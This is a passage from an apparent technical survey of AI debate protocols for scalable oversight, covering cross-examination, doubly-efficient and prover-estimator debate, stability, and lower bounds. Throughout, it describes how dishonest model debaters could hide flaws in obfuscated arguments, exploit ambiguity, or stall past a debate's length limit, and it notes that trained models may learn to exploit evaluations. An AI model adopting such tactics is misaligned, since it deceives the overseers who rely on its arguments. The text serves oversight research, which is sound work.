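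Recursive reward modelling has the same problem if helpers divide an evaluation in the same way. Suppose a report's conclusion depends on 1,000 steps, and each helper correctly says that its step is 99.9% likely to be right. Even if the helpers know from other evidence that the conclusion is false, they can't report that by assessing their own steps. This can happen without any dishonesty, although a model in training may learn to write reports that exploit it.

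### What cross-examination fixes

The dishonest debaters also used ambiguity. In a physics debate, "the tension in the string is constant" might mean that it is the same along the whole string or that it does not change over time. A debater can leave this unclear and later pick whichever meaning suits its argument.

Cross-examination, which Barnes, Christiano and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Writeup*, removes this freedom. The system saves a copy of the debater at each statement, and the opponent can later ask that copy what the statement meant. The copy does not know which part of the argument is now in dispute, so it cannot adapt its reply. If the copy says "along the whole string" and the debater now says "over time", the opponent shows the judge both answers. With a language model, removing the later messages from its context is enough to create such a copy. Human debaters cannot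 be copied, so Barnes and Christiano suggested putting the question to a teammate who has seen only the earlier part of the debate.

Debaters with unlimited computing power can use cross-examination to settle questions in NEXP, a class that contains PSPACE and allows exponentially long supporting arguments. The dishonest debater has to commit to every detail of its argument in advance, and the honest debater then points to the flawed detail.

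But a consistent argument can still be obfuscated. In the RSA-2048 example, copies of the debater could all give the same answers about every range. One of those answers would be false, but the honest debater still would not know which one to challenge. Barnes and Christiano argue that if debaters are limited to polynomial time, judges can essentially trust only conclusions in a class called MA. Each of these conclusions has a supporting argument that is short enough to write out and that an efficient checker can verify using coin tosses.

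### Writing out every step

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras accept this restriction and show how little the judge then has to do. They consider a procedure M whose instructions both debaters know, such as a plan for reviewing research. Some steps are mechanical, while others need human judgement. The paper models this judgement as an oracle, a black box that answers any yes-or-no question in one step. A person answers when the verifier consults the oracle during training, while a debater consulting it predicts what a person would say.

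"Doubly efficient" refers to limits on both the honest debater and the verifier. The honest debater's computing time may grow only polynomially with the length of the question, and it must be able to win within that limit even if its opponent has unlimited time. The verifier must do far less work than carrying out the computation M would take, and ideally consults people about only a fixed number of steps.

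Suppose M is a plan for finding out whether caffeine helps students learn. It says to collect studies, leave out those with clear methodological flaws and combine the rest. With cross-examination, the protocol for judgements that never vary has three steps:

1. The proposer carries out the plan and writes down the result of every step, including whether each study is flawed.
2. The critic carries out the plan too and names a step where the proposer went wrong, such as leaving out a sound study. It also identifies the earlier entries on which that step depends.
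3. The verifier reads those entries and checks that one step, asking a person about the study if necessary. If the step is wrong, the critic wins. Otherwise the proposer wins.

If the proposer's final answer is wrong, at least one step must be wrong, and a critic that carries out the plan will find it. A challenge can succeed only if a step is wrong. With 1,000 steps, the critic may have to check all of them, but the verifier checks only one. A dishonest proposer cannot choose how to split up the question, because M fixes the steps and the critic can carry out each one.

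People often disagree about whether a study is flawed, so the protocol's version for random steps also covers human judgements. The proposer might predict that three quarters of people would find a flaw. If the critic objects, the verifier compares this prediction with the answers of a sample of people.

The table gives the main theorems, leaving out constant factors. T is the number of steps in M, S is the memory it uses and l is the length of a question to the oracle.

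| Judgements and rules | Honest debater's time | Verifier's time | How often the honest side wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, without cross-examination | T log T | S log T | Always |
| Fixed, with cross-examination | T log T | l log T | Always |
| Random, with cross-examination | K²T log T | K² + l log T | At least 60% of the time |

Without cross-examination, the debaters repeatedly halve the computation, as in the proof of the PSPACE theorem. K measures how sensitive the result is to people's answers. If the probability of each answer changes by at most δ, the probability that M outputs "yes" must change by less than Kδ. Suppose a plan succeeds only if 1,000 independent judgements are all "yes". If each has a 99.99% chance of being "yes", the plan succeeds about 90% of the time. If that chance falls to 99.9%, the plan succeeds only 37% of the time, so K must be about 600 or more. The theorem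 is most useful when K stays small no matter how long the computation is.

The same approach works if the proposer must also come up with the plan. M then requires the debaters to check the justification for every part of the plan before carrying it out. In the theorems, the honest proposer's time counts only from when it has a plan, so they do not guarantee that it can find one.

### What the honest debater must be able to do

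An honest debater must be able to carry out every step of M and predict human judgements accurately. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras acknowledge that this requirement may overestimate what the models can do. They also leave open what happens when human judgements are systematically wrong.

The protocol leaves out answers that a model can reach but cannot justify in a feasible number of human-checkable steps. For example, a model might predict from experience that a drug will be toxic but be unable to justify the prediction this way. The protocol also leaves out questions whose supporting arguments are exponentially long, although the original debate protocol was meant to handle them.

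Even a feasible argument can be burdensome to write out. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* gives the example of a programmer who would have to document how and why every piece of code works before a reviewer raised any objection. The paper brings back recursive debate and avoids obfuscation by requiring arguments to be stable. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) lists as an open problem whether such a protocol could also bring back counterarguments and cross-examination.

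A single oracle represents the limits of human judgement but not the limits of the model's own intuition, so *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* uses two oracles to study both. The 2025 post *An Alignment Safety Case Sketch Based on Debate* still lists a solution to obfuscated arguments among debate's requirements, along with good human input and guarantees that training explores enough strategies.

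### Human judgement as a black box

A theorem relativises if it remains true when all parties can consult the same oracle, whatever that oracle is. Theorists want this because they can ask people questions but cannot write out human judgement as a formula. In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) quote the UK AISI team's view that "an interactive proof result must relativize" to be relevant to AI safety. The requirement matters less when a program can make the final check, as with computer-checked mathematical proofs.

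Several famous results do not apply when part of the computation is a human judgement. One is the single-prover result IP = PSPACE, whose proof turns logic into arithmetic. The proof replaces "x and y" with xy, and "x or y" with 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y). These formulas agree with ordinary logic when x and y are 0 or 1, but the verifier can also evaluate them at other numbers, such as 5 and 7. A lying prover's claims about the resulting formula are very likely to fail at a randomly chosen number. If part of the formula is a person's judgement about whether a study is flawed, the verifier cannot evaluate that part at 5 or 7.

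The debate theorem relativises because its game consists of alternating choices followed by a check, and the game works the same way if the check includes asking a person.

*How to Avoid Debate* explains why a single prover cannot replace debate for every computation with an oracle. Suppose the result depends on whether an odd number of people would answer "yes" to 1,000 separate questions. A prover that misreports one answer reverses the result, and ten random checks have a 1% chance of finding the false answer. A critic that knows all 1,000 answers can point to the false one, so the verifier needs to check only that answer.

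### Replacing the critic with a more expensive judge

However, *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, October 2026) proved that any debate of this kind with an efficient honest critic can be turned into a protocol with one prover. The verifier runs the honest critic's strategy itself, exchanges the same messages with the proposer and gives the same verdict as the original judge. True claims still succeed because the honest proposer could beat any critic, and false claims still fail because the honest critic's strategy already defeated them.

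The new verifier has to do the critic's work as well as the judge's. In the example with 1,000 answers, it asks all 1,000 questions, so the result is consistent with the impossibility of efficient verification with one prover. The construction also does not cover the original 2018 debate, where the honest critic may need more than polynomial time.

The second debater is therefore unnecessary if the verifier can do the critic's work itself. But that work may include thousands of predictions of human judgement, and if the verifier cannot rely on a model's predictions, people would have to make those judgements instead. Developers also do not start with a program for the honest critic. They hope that training will produce one. If they already had a critic they could trust, they could make it part of the judge.

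*How to Avoid Debate* objects that debate needs two equally capable models, one of which argues truthfully, and offers ways to use a single prover that take less computing power. One requires the computation to be robust, meaning its result stays the same even if a small fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. A prover defending a false result then has to misreport more than that fraction of the answers, so the verifier can catch it by checking on the order of 1/ε answers at random.

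Guan and colleagues make this more efficient by rewinding the prover model. The verifier saves the model's state, asks a question, restores the saved state and asks another. As in cross-examination, the model cannot adapt its answer to the other questions, but the verifier asks them itself, so no opponent is needed. The guarantee fails if the model can store information somewhere that the verifier does not rewind. In a test using the handwritten-digit judge as the oracle, the verifier made a median of about 76 queries, even when the computation itself made 67 million. For computations with fewer than about seven million queries, though, it took longer than running the computation directly. *Incrementally Verifiable Oracle Aided Computation* (2026) uses cryptography to remove the back-and-forth and covers robust computations too.

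Robustness excludes arguments in which one false step among 1,000 reverses the conclusion, which are the arguments obfuscation relies on. For these, Chiesa and colleagues propose that whoever acts as the oracle, such as a physician or a laboratory, digitally signs every answer. A prover can then show that all 1,000 answers are genuine without the verifier asking again. The protocol needs neither robustness nor an honest critic, but the verifier has to trust the signer to sign only genuine answers and keep the signing key secret.

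## Debates limited to stable decompositions

When a single false step is enough to reverse a conclusion, it can stay hidden among 1,000 true ones. If reversing the conclusion took hundreds of false steps, a few random checks would probably find one. Scientists who combine many studies already check for this kind of weakness by leaving out one study at a time and seeing whether the overall result changes.

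Two debate protocols favour arguments that would pass such a test. Both are recursive, meaning that a debater splits a claim into parts and the debate continues on one of them. The tradeoff is that some correct but delicate arguments will lose.

### Estimating instead of locating the flaw

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras give the second debater an easier job. In earlier recursive debates, it had to say which part of an argument was false. Here it is an estimator, which only has to say how likely each part is to be true. The first debater, the prover, chooses where to continue:

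1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives the probability that the true answer is yes. A random draw with that probability produces a yes or a no, and the prover receives a small payment if the draw matches its answer.
2. The prover says whether the estimator's probability for the current claim is too low, too high or about right. It then splits the claim into parts.
3. The estimator gives a probability for each part, which may depend on how the earlier parts turned out. Random draws with these probabilities mark each part true or false, and an agreed rule, such as a majority vote, combines the results into a verdict on the current claim.
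4. The estimator pays the prover if the verdict differs from the estimator's earlier probability in the direction the prover predicted. If it differs in the other direction, the prover pays.
5. The prover picks one part, which becomes the current claim, and the debaters repeat steps 2 to 4.
6. After the last split, the judge decides whether the remaining claim is true, and this decision takes the place of the random verdict.

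The payment in each round is

w × a × (v − p),

where p is the estimator's probability for the current claim and v is 1 if the verdict is "true" and 0 if it is "false". The prover's prediction a is 1 for "too low", −1 for "too high" and 0 for "about right". The weight w grows by a fixed factor ρ each round and reaches 1 when the judge decides. With ρ = 4 and three splits, the weights are 1/64, 1/16, 1/4 and 1, and the payment in the first step is 1/256.

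Code review works similarly. A reviewer who cannot find a bug in a long program can often tell which parts are likely to contain one, and can ask for tests of those parts.

### Why a hidden flaw earns nothing

Suppose the prover falsely claims that RSA-2048 is prime. It divides the possible factors into 100 ranges and claims for each range that it contains no factor. Both debaters know that the number is not prime, but neither can tell which of the 100 claims is false.

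The estimator gives the main claim a probability of 0%, so the prover receives no reward in the first step. The estimator then claims that exactly one range contains a factor and that each range is equally likely, which gives every part a 99% chance of being true. The random draws always mark exactly one part false, so the verdict on the main claim is "false", as the estimator predicted, and neither player is penalised.

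Now the prover has to pick a range. If it says that 99% is too low, it gains 0.01 when the claim about that range is true and loses 0.99 when it is false. Leaving aside the weight, its expected gain is

0.99 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.

The prover also gains nothing on average by saying "too high". If it splits the chosen range into 100 smaller ones, the estimator can divide its 1% probability evenly among them, giving each a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing the factor. The prover can gain on average only if it knows more about where the factor is than the estimates reflect.

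The protection therefore depends on the estimator having the information the prover has. In the theorem, the estimator can consult the prover's strategy at every step of its own computation. In the discussion under the post *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), Irving says that two similar models could satisfy this condition if the estimator can read the prover's thoughts or context. A different or stronger prover might be able to steer an argument in ways the estimator could not defend against.

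### Why an honest argument has to be stable

A dishonest estimator can use the same trick against a sound argument. Suppose the prover gives 1,000 true steps, and the estimator falsely says that exactly one is wrong, with each equally likely. Its estimate of the probability that a given step is correct is only 0.1 percentage points too low, but together the estimates imply that the conclusion is false. Whichever step the prover picks, the judge finds it correct and the estimator loses only 0.001.

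An honest prover therefore needs a split in which small errors about the parts cannot add up to a large error about the conclusion. A split is ρ-stable if

error in the conclusion's probability ≤ ρ × largest error in any part's probability.

A 2026 revision of *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* corrected a mistake in the main theorem that came from the 2025 version's definition of stability. That definition limited the error in each estimate given the outcomes of the earlier parts. The errors may occur together, as they do when the estimator's answer is that exactly one step is wrong.

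To see how stability helps, suppose a claim is true because 66 of 99 papers support it, and the estimator gives it a probability of 20%. For this split, ρ is about 4. With one split, the payment in the first step is 1/16, so the estimator saves 0.8 × 1/16 = 0.05 by lying. The prover then says that 20% is too low. If the estimator now gives accurate probabilities for the papers, the verdict is "true" and the estimator pays 1/4 × 0.8 = 0.20. If it keeps lying so that the verdict matches its 20%, its probability for at least one paper must be wrong by at least 0.8/4 = 0.20. The prover picks that paper, the judge checks it, and the estimator pays at least 0.20. In both cases, the estimator pays more than the 0.05 it saved by lying in the first step.

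With d splits, the protocol has these guarantees:

| | Completeness | Soundness |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions | The prover can answer every part correctly, and every split is ρ-stable | The estimator can consult the prover's strategy and use somewhat more computation |
| Guarantee | An honest prover earns at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ on average, whatever the estimator does | Some estimator limits the prover's average payoff to P/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η |

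P is the share of questions the prover answers correctly, and η is a margin that a larger estimator can reduce. Completeness still holds if the conditions fail on a small share of questions. Soundness does not depend on stability, so a liar gains nothing by choosing an unstable split.

The guaranteed reward for honesty can be small. With ρ = 4 and three splits, it is only 1/256, or about 0.004. A prover that lies on 2% of questions loses about 0.00008 in reward, so η must be even smaller to make those lies unprofitable. The estimator's size grows in proportion to 1/η². The bound on its size also contains a factor of at least 4^q, where q is the number of parts in each split. With 99 parts, that factor is about 4 × 10⁵⁹, so the theorem is useful only when each split has few parts.

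### A refutation that may be hard to learn

The soundness proof shows that a suitable estimator exists but does not give a practical way to find one. It starts with an estimator that treats every outcome as equally likely. Whenever the prover has a way to tell the estimates from the truth, the proof adjusts the estimates to remove that difference. Only a limited number of adjustments are needed, so the final estimator is reasonably small. But each adjustment uses the true answers, which would take exponential computation to obtain, so according to the paper nobody can run this procedure.

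Training would have to find the estimator some other way, using rewards that depend on the judge's decision at the end of each debate. In the discussion of Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Jacob Pfau asks whether the existence of a small estimator is too weak a result to matter in practice. The proof rules out the possibility that every successful estimator would need vastly more computation than the prover, but it does not show that training can find a successful estimator. Guan and Hou (2026) trained small language models as prover and estimator in *When Debate Fails*, and the models did not reach the intended equilibrium.

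### Refusing sensitive splits

Li and colleagues avoid this difficulty by giving the critic a strategy it can compute from the structure of the argument. Their protocol covers the same class of problems but does not ask the critic to estimate anything:

1. The proposer answers the question.
2. It splits its claim into parts and says which parts are true. These answers must imply the original claim under the agreed rule, or the proposer loses.
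3. The critic calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in these answers. If the sensitivity exceeds a fixed limit, the proposer loses.
4. Otherwise, the critic picks a part at random, with probabilities that come from the same calculation, and the proposer has to defend its answer about that part.
5. After d splits, the judge checks the remaining answer. The proposer wins if it is right.

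People must also be able to verify easily that the parts settle the claim. For example, if the claim is judged by whether most correct papers support it, everyone has to accept that such a majority would establish it. The critic doesn't have to know whether any paper is sound.

The measure of sensitivity is called fractional block sensitivity. A set of parts is a reversing set if changing the answers to all of them would reverse the conclusion. In a 1,000-step proof, any single step is a reversing set. If the proposer says that 66 of 99 papers support a claim, any 17 of the 66 form a reversing set, because only 49 would remain, which is less than half.

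Fractional block sensitivity assigns a weight w to each reversing set S and makes the total weight as large as possible:

ρ = max Σ w(S), where every w(S) ≥ 0 and the weights of the sets containing any one part add up to at most 1.

This is a linear program, which maximises a sum subject to limits on other sums. It describes the dishonest estimator's best plan in prover-estimator debate, which is to spread its false doubts over the reversing sets while keeping its error about each part small. The revised version of *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* shows that a split is ρ-stable exactly when its fractional block sensitivity is at most ρ.

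Every linear program has a dual, a second program with the same optimal value. Here the dual gives each part i a weight t(i) and makes the total as small as possible:

ρ = min Σ t(i), where every t(i) ≥ 0 and the weights of the parts in every reversing set add up to at least 1.

The critic picks part i with probability t(i)/ρ, where t(i) is the part's weight. If the proposer's claim is false, correcting the parts it answered wrongly would reverse the conclusion, so those parts form a reversing set. Their weights add up to at least 1, so the critic picks one of them with probability at least 1/ρ.

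With 66 favourable papers, the best weights are 1/17 for each of the 66 and zero for the rest, for a total of 66/17, or about 3.9. Li and colleagues get exactly 4 by working with fractions of a large literature. If two thirds of the papers supposedly support a false claim, at least one sixth of all papers must be misreported, which is (1/6)/(2/3) = 1/4 of the supposedly favourable papers.

| Papers out of 99 that the proposer calls favourable | Misreported papers needed to reverse the majority | ρ | Result with a limit of 4 |
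|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 50 | The proposer loses |
| 55 | 6 | 9.2 | The proposer loses |
| 66 | 17 | 3.9 | The debate continues |
| 80 | 31 | 2.6 | The debate continues |
| 99 | 50 | 2.0 | The debate continues |

A proposer therefore loses if only 50 papers support its claim, even if the claim is true. It needs to find another argument for the claim or make a more modest claim.

For a rule such as majority vote, the critic can find the weights by symmetry. Other rules may be harder, because 99 parts have about 6 × 10²⁹ subsets and any of them might be a reversing set.

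### Three levels of splitting

Suppose each paper's reliability depends on 99 further claims, and each of those on 99 more. The tree then has 99³ = 970,299 leaves. If the original claim is false and every split has a sensitivity of at most 4, the critic has at least a 1/4 chance of moving from a false claim to a false part at each level. The chance that the debate ends at a false leaf is therefore at least

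(1/4)³ = 1/64.

In a single run, a liar may escape detection 63 times out of 64. If the debaters repeat the random choices 293 times, the chance of catching the liar at least once is 1 − (63/64)²⁹³, or about 99%. The judge checks one leaf per run, so this takes 293 human judgements instead of 970,299.

This calculation assumes that the judge makes no mistakes. With so many checks, a careless judge is likely to reject an honest proposer at least once, as in the conference-schedule example. For an honest proposer to have a 95% chance of passing all 293 runs, the judge's error rate would have to be at most about 1 in 5,700. Allowing an occasional failure would help only if the judge's errors were much rarer than 1 in 64. Stability limits the effect of errors within an argument but does not protect an honest proposer from the judge's errors at the leaves.

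The two protocols compare as follows:

| | Prover-estimator debate | Protocol by Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Second debater's task | Estimate how likely each part is to be true | Measure the sensitivity of the split and pick a part |
| Who chooses the next part | The prover | The critic |
| Protection against false answers | On average over questions | For each question |
| Type of guarantee | Stackelberg | Dominant strategy |
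| Honest second debater | The proof shows that one exists | The protocol gives its instructions |

In the protocol by Li and colleagues, the chance of catching a lie in a single run is at least 1/ρᵈ for every false claim, whatever the proposer's strategy. A guarantee that held only on average across claims could fail on the most important questions.

The critic's instructions are explicit, so a program could carry them out. The construction by Chiesa and colleagues, which lets a verifier act as an efficient honest critic, should therefore work here. A second model could still help in practice, because if it can identify the false part, it can pick that part immediately, whereas the guarantee relies only on random choice.

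### Robust computations

Low sensitivity is closely related to the robustness condition in *How to Avoid Debate*, which requires a result to hold even if up to a fraction ε of people's answers are changed. Changing an early answer may also change which questions come later, but only the directly changed answers count toward ε.

Li and colleagues point out that robustness is a special case of low sensitivity. If a robust computation consults people ℓ times, giving each answer a weight of 1/(εℓ) satisfies the conditions of the dual, and the weights sum to 1/ε.

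Fractional block sensitivity also allows unequal weights. Suppose a review involves 1,000 judgements, but its conclusion depends only on whether the largest trial is sound. Changing that one judgement can reverse the conclusion, so the computation is not robust in any useful sense. But the critic can put all the weight on the largest trial, so ρ is 1 and a single check is enough.

The single-prover protocols also require everyone to fix the whole computation in advance, whereas the proposer in a recursive debate can decide how to split each claim during the debate.

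### The cost of treating judgement as a black box

Li and colleagues prove that no protocol in this framework can do much better. Suppose every split has a sensitivity of at least ρ and every leaf asks a different question. To give the right answer with probability at least 1 − ε whatever the human judgements are, the critic and judge together must then ask at least

(1 − 2ε)ρᵈ

questions. With ρ = 4, three levels and 99% reliability, that is at least 63 questions, compared with 293 in the example above.

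The proof relies on errors in leaves that the checker is unlikely to ask about. If a checker asks m questions, its chances of asking about each leaf add up to at most m. Because the tree is sensitive, it must have a reversing set for which the checker has at most an m/ρᵈ chance of asking about any leaf in the set. Changing the answers in that set reverses the correct conclusion, but the checker usually sees nothing different. This holds even if the checker can see the whole argument and question the proposer freely.

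The count includes questions that the critic answers by predicting human judgements. Doubly-efficient debate can leave the judge only one question to answer, but its debaters would still have to work through the whole tree, which has 970,299 leaves in the example.

The bound applies because the protocol treats human judgement as a black box, so the critic learns nothing about other papers by asking what a person would say about one. If answers were related in a known way, one question could test many of them at once. *How to Avoid Debate* shows this for an oracle whose answers follow a low-degree polynomial, a formula that adds and multiplies its inputs only a limited number of times. Two different such polynomials disagree at almost every point, so a prover that misreports even one answer will probably fail a check at a single random point. This works even when one wrong answer could change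 the result of the computation.

A database can be encoded in this form, but Li and colleagues consider it implausible that similar methods would work for human judgement. They suggest instead either relaxing the black-box assumption in another way or using the critic's ability to solve the same problems as the proposer.

### Which real arguments are stable

The sensitivity of an argument depends on how its parts support the conclusion.

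| Argument | What must be wrong if the conclusion is false | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| A proof with 1,000 steps | At least one step | 1,000 |
| A causal chain with ten links, all necessary | At least one link | 10 |
| Agreement among 66 of 99 papers | At least 17 of the 66 | 3.9 |
| An objection that a proof fails at step 412 | The claim that step 412 is false | 1 |

Splitting a long proof into smaller pieces does not help. A split into halves has a sensitivity of only 2, within the limit of 4. But reaching one step of a 1,024-step proof takes ten splits, and 2¹⁰ is 1,024, so checking takes about as much work as reading every step. The prime-counting debate has the same problem, because both counts have to be right at each split. For numbers up to 2¹⁰⁰, random choices would have only about a 1 in 2¹⁰⁰ chance of finding the false count.

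Sometimes a different argument for the same conclusion is more stable. Suppose a proposer claims that a subsidy raises employment. It could argue through a chain of ten links, from the subsidy to firms' costs, prices, sales and hiring, but one false link would defeat the argument. If 99 regions have tried the subsidy, the proposer could instead argue that employment rose in most of them compared with similar regions. It might take many false reports to reverse that conclusion. The proposer can argue this way only if such evidence exists, which is less likely for a new policy or an unprecedented technology.

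Brown-Cohen and Irving give a general method for making arguments stable, which takes a majority vote among several independent pieces of evidence for each human judgement. Their result uses the 2025 definition of stability. Under fractional block sensitivity, adding evidence for each step does not make a long proof stable, because a liar can concentrate the errors on one step. If each of 1,000 steps has five supporting sources and needs three of them to be correct, a liar has to falsify only three of the 5,000 sources, so ρ is 5,000/3, or about 1,667. The extra sources do protect against accidental errors.

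The sources also have to be independent. Five reviews may agree because they all rely on the same flawed trial, so a majority vote can be wrong even though the argument looks stable. The protocol cannot detect this, so somebody has to establish independence by other means. Brown-Cohen and Irving leave open whether people can do so reliably.

The prover must also be able to answer the parts. Irving notes that mathematicians can re-encode a problem so that plenty of independent evidence always exists, but the prover may be unable to answer the resulting questions.

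Barnes thinks the protocol should not substantially change people's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. A judge could always stay safe by ignoring every argument that might hide a flaw. The original difficulty was to stay safe without also rejecting long honest arguments, and Barnes says prover-estimator debate does not solve this difficulty in the examples that first illustrated it. In some of those examples, such as the proof that a primality test works, an honest debater could quickly find a flaw if there were one. Barnes would like a protocol that accepts such arguments but rejects those whose flaws the debaters could not find.

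Nobody knows how often questions of practical interest have stable arguments. Pfau suggests testing this with questions about whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another, where the debaters can see the textbook's proof and the judge cannot. A dishonest debater could present a different proof that is also correct, so the judge would have to decide which approach a textbook would naturally take. Pfau says it is unclear what independent evidence would look like in such a case.

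## Depth and the amount of human judgement a debate needs

An argument may have more levels than a judge has time to follow, even when every split in it is stable. Every real debate has a limit on the number of statements, and some disputes will reach that limit before they get to anything the judge can check.

### Debates that stop too early

Irving and colleagues illustrate the problem with a game in which one player, the maximiser, wants to end on a high number and the other, the minimiser, wants to end on a low one. The players debate whether the value of the game is at most 4, but the debate allows only two moves, one each. The table adapts their example. The maximiser moves first, and a third move would be the maximiser's choice between 5 and 3.

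| Game | Minimiser's options if the maximiser goes left | Minimiser's options if the maximiser goes right | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | End on 4, or allow a third move | End on 2 or 7 | 4 |
| B | End on 10, or allow a third move | End on 2 or 7 | 5 |

In game A, the minimiser can prove its claim within two moves by answering left with 4 and right with 2, so the longer path makes no difference. In game B, the maximiser goes left. Ending on 10 would refute the minimiser's claim, so the minimiser allows a third move, and the debate stops with the value unknown. The maximiser has shown that two moves cannot establish the minimiser's claim, though not that the value is 5.

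The judge should reward an admission of ignorance only if the debater can defend it, so a maximiser that says "two moves cannot settle this" wins game B and loses game A. Go resembles game A. Professional games rarely last more than 400 moves, although people have constructed artificial games that last more than 10⁴⁷ moves.

The same rule applies to the debate about holidays. A debater may say that Alaska and Bali are too different to compare. The opponent then names an advantage of Bali, and the debater must answer with an advantage of Alaska that the judge cannot weigh against it. If Alaska has no such advantage, the opponent defeats the claim.

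Judges have to apply the rule strictly enough that pleading ignorance is not always the best strategy, since that would make debate useless. Developers would notice if debaters pleaded ignorance all the time, but they might not notice if a debater answered confidently when it should have admitted ignorance and its opponent could not convince the judge that the confidence was unjustified.

### The horizon effect

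Game programs with a fixed search depth have a similar weakness, which the chess programmer Hans Berliner named the horizon effect in 1973. A program that searches six moves ahead might find that it will lose a trapped bishop on the sixth. If it first gives up a pawn in a way that forces a reply, the loss of the bishop moves to the eighth move, beyond its search depth. The program then counts only the pawn as lost, so it gives up the pawn and later loses the bishop as well.

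A debater can also delay a refutation past the debate's length limit. If its opponent needs six statements to expose a false claim, raising a side issue that takes two statements to resolve may be enough to save the claim. The chess program delays refutations by accident, and this distorts only its own evaluation. But training would teach a debater to stall, because it is rewarded when it wins this way.

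Chess programs reduce the problem by searching further whenever a position is unsettled, for example when a capture is pending. A debate could likewise continue until the judge's opinion settles, but a liar could then try to stall by keeping it unsettled. Rewarding justified ignorance limits the damage, because the liar gains nothing by stalling if the honest debater can show that the question is still open when the debate reaches its limit.

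### Halving a long process

A debate can settle a dispute about a long sequence of steps in far fewer rounds than there are steps. In the halving method behind the PSPACE theorem, the proposer states the midpoint of the disputed stretch in each round, and the dispute narrows to one half. A dispute over n steps therefore takes about log₂ n rounds, or about 20 for a million steps and 30 for a billion.

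Blockchain developers already use this method in rollups, which are systems that process transactions away from the main blockchain and post the results there, where others can challenge them. *A Secure Sequencer and Data Availability Committee for Rollups (Extended Version)* (2025) describes a program that checks whether a transaction belongs to a batch of 4,096. The program runs for about 2²¹ instructions, so a dispute about it takes 21 moves per player.

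*Specular* (2022) describes an earlier version, in which a client with little computing power gives the same job to two servers that do not collude. If their results differ, the client makes them narrow down the disagreement. The servers send a short fingerprint of each state, which they cannot later match to a different state. The client gets the right result as long as one server is honest.

These systems work because the computation is deterministic. Each step has only one correct result, so two honest servers would report identical states. If two servers' reports differ, at least one is wrong.

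The debaters must also be able to state briefly what the reasoning has reached by its halfway point. Irving and colleagues suggest that a long chain of reasoning can be rearranged by stating the conclusion of its first half and then choosing which half to discuss. A bank balance after 500 transactions is easy to state, but an investigator's understanding halfway through a year of research may not fit into a brief statement.

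Statistical claims have a similar difficulty. The debaters can dispute the average of a million measurements by splitting the data into smaller and smaller sets, which again takes 20 rounds. But they have to calculate the average of every disputed set and describe each set in terms the judge understands.

### When the process is random

Halving fails if the steps are random. Suppose a simulated outbreak grows or shrinks each day with equal probability, and a dishonest proposer reports that it grew on all 30 days. The chance of 30 straight days of growth is about one in a billion, but growth on any single day is plausible, so the critic can't point to a false step.

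Irving and colleagues discuss three possible remedies:

- The question could fix the random numbers in advance, which makes the simulation deterministic. But an honest debater would then have to work out one exact course of events, which trained models probably could not learn to do, especially for a chaotic process.
- The critic could point to a statistic that behaves implausibly, such as 30 days of growth in a row. Irving and colleagues doubt that such a statistic always exists.
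- The critic could present another plausible run with a different ending. That is a fair reply to a misleading run, but a dishonest critic could use it to cast doubt on a typical one.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* takes the choice of noise away from the proposer. At each step, both debaters pick a number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's, then add the two numbers and drop any whole part. If the proposer picks 0.70 and the critic 0.85, the result is 0.55. The outbreak grows if the result is at most the reported probability of growth, here 0.5, so on this day it shrinks. As long as one debater picks its number at random, the result is random whatever the other does.

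The proposer can still misreport the probabilities slightly. Over 10,000 days, reporting a 50.5% chance of growth instead of 50% raises the chance of more than 5,050 days of growth from about 16% to about 50%. The verifier would need tens of thousands of samples to detect this error on any one day. The theorem therefore depends on K, which measures how strongly small errors in the steps affect the result. The protocol saves work only if K is well below the square root of the number of steps, which is 1,000 for a million steps.

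The number of human judgements does not grow with the length of the process if K stays fixed, but it can still be enormous. When the critic challenges a step, the verifier samples it

192 × (150K)² × ln 100

times. If the step is a human judgement, that means about 20 million answers even for K = 1. A tighter proof might need fewer, but "constant" in the theorem does not mean small.

### How few bits a judge can read

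In February 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced debate query complexity, a measure of how much of a debate the judge has to read. They consider a known function f that turns n input bits into one output bit. One debater argues that the output is 0 and the other that it is 1. The judge reads bits of the transcript or the input one at a time, and can choose each bit based on what it has already read. The debate query complexity of f is the smallest number of bits that always suffices for a correct verdict when the honest debater plays well.

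A circuit of seven gates can determine whether a string of eight bits contains an odd number of ones. Each gate outputs 1 if its two inputs differ. The string 10110101 contains five ones, so the correct output is 1, but the proposer claims 0. The proposer has to write down a value for every gate.

| Gate | Inputs | True output | Proposer's claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bits 1 and 2 (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
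| 2 | Bits 3 and 4 (1, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | Bits 5 and 6 (0, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | Bits 7 and 8 (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | Gates 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | Gates 3 and 4 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 (final) | Gates 5 and 6 | 1 | 0 |

The claims for gates 6 and 7 are wrong, but they follow from the earlier claims. Gate 3 is the only gate whose claimed output does not follow from its inputs, and the critic points to it. The verifier reads three bits to learn which gate the critic means, then one bit for that gate's claimed output and two for its inputs. These six bits are enough for the verifier to see that the proposer is wrong.

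With eight bits this hardly saves anything, but the same method settles the question for a million bits by reading 23. The general bounds are as follows:

| Situation | Bits the verifier reads | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The function depends on all n input bits | At least log₂ n | 20 for a million input bits |
| The same, with a verifier that chooses at random and may err a third of the time | At least log₂ n − 3 | 17 for a million input bits |
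| A circuit with s gates computes the function | At most log₂ s + 3 | 23 for a million gates |
| A circuit of depth D computes the function | At most D + 1 | 1,001 for a depth of 1,000 |

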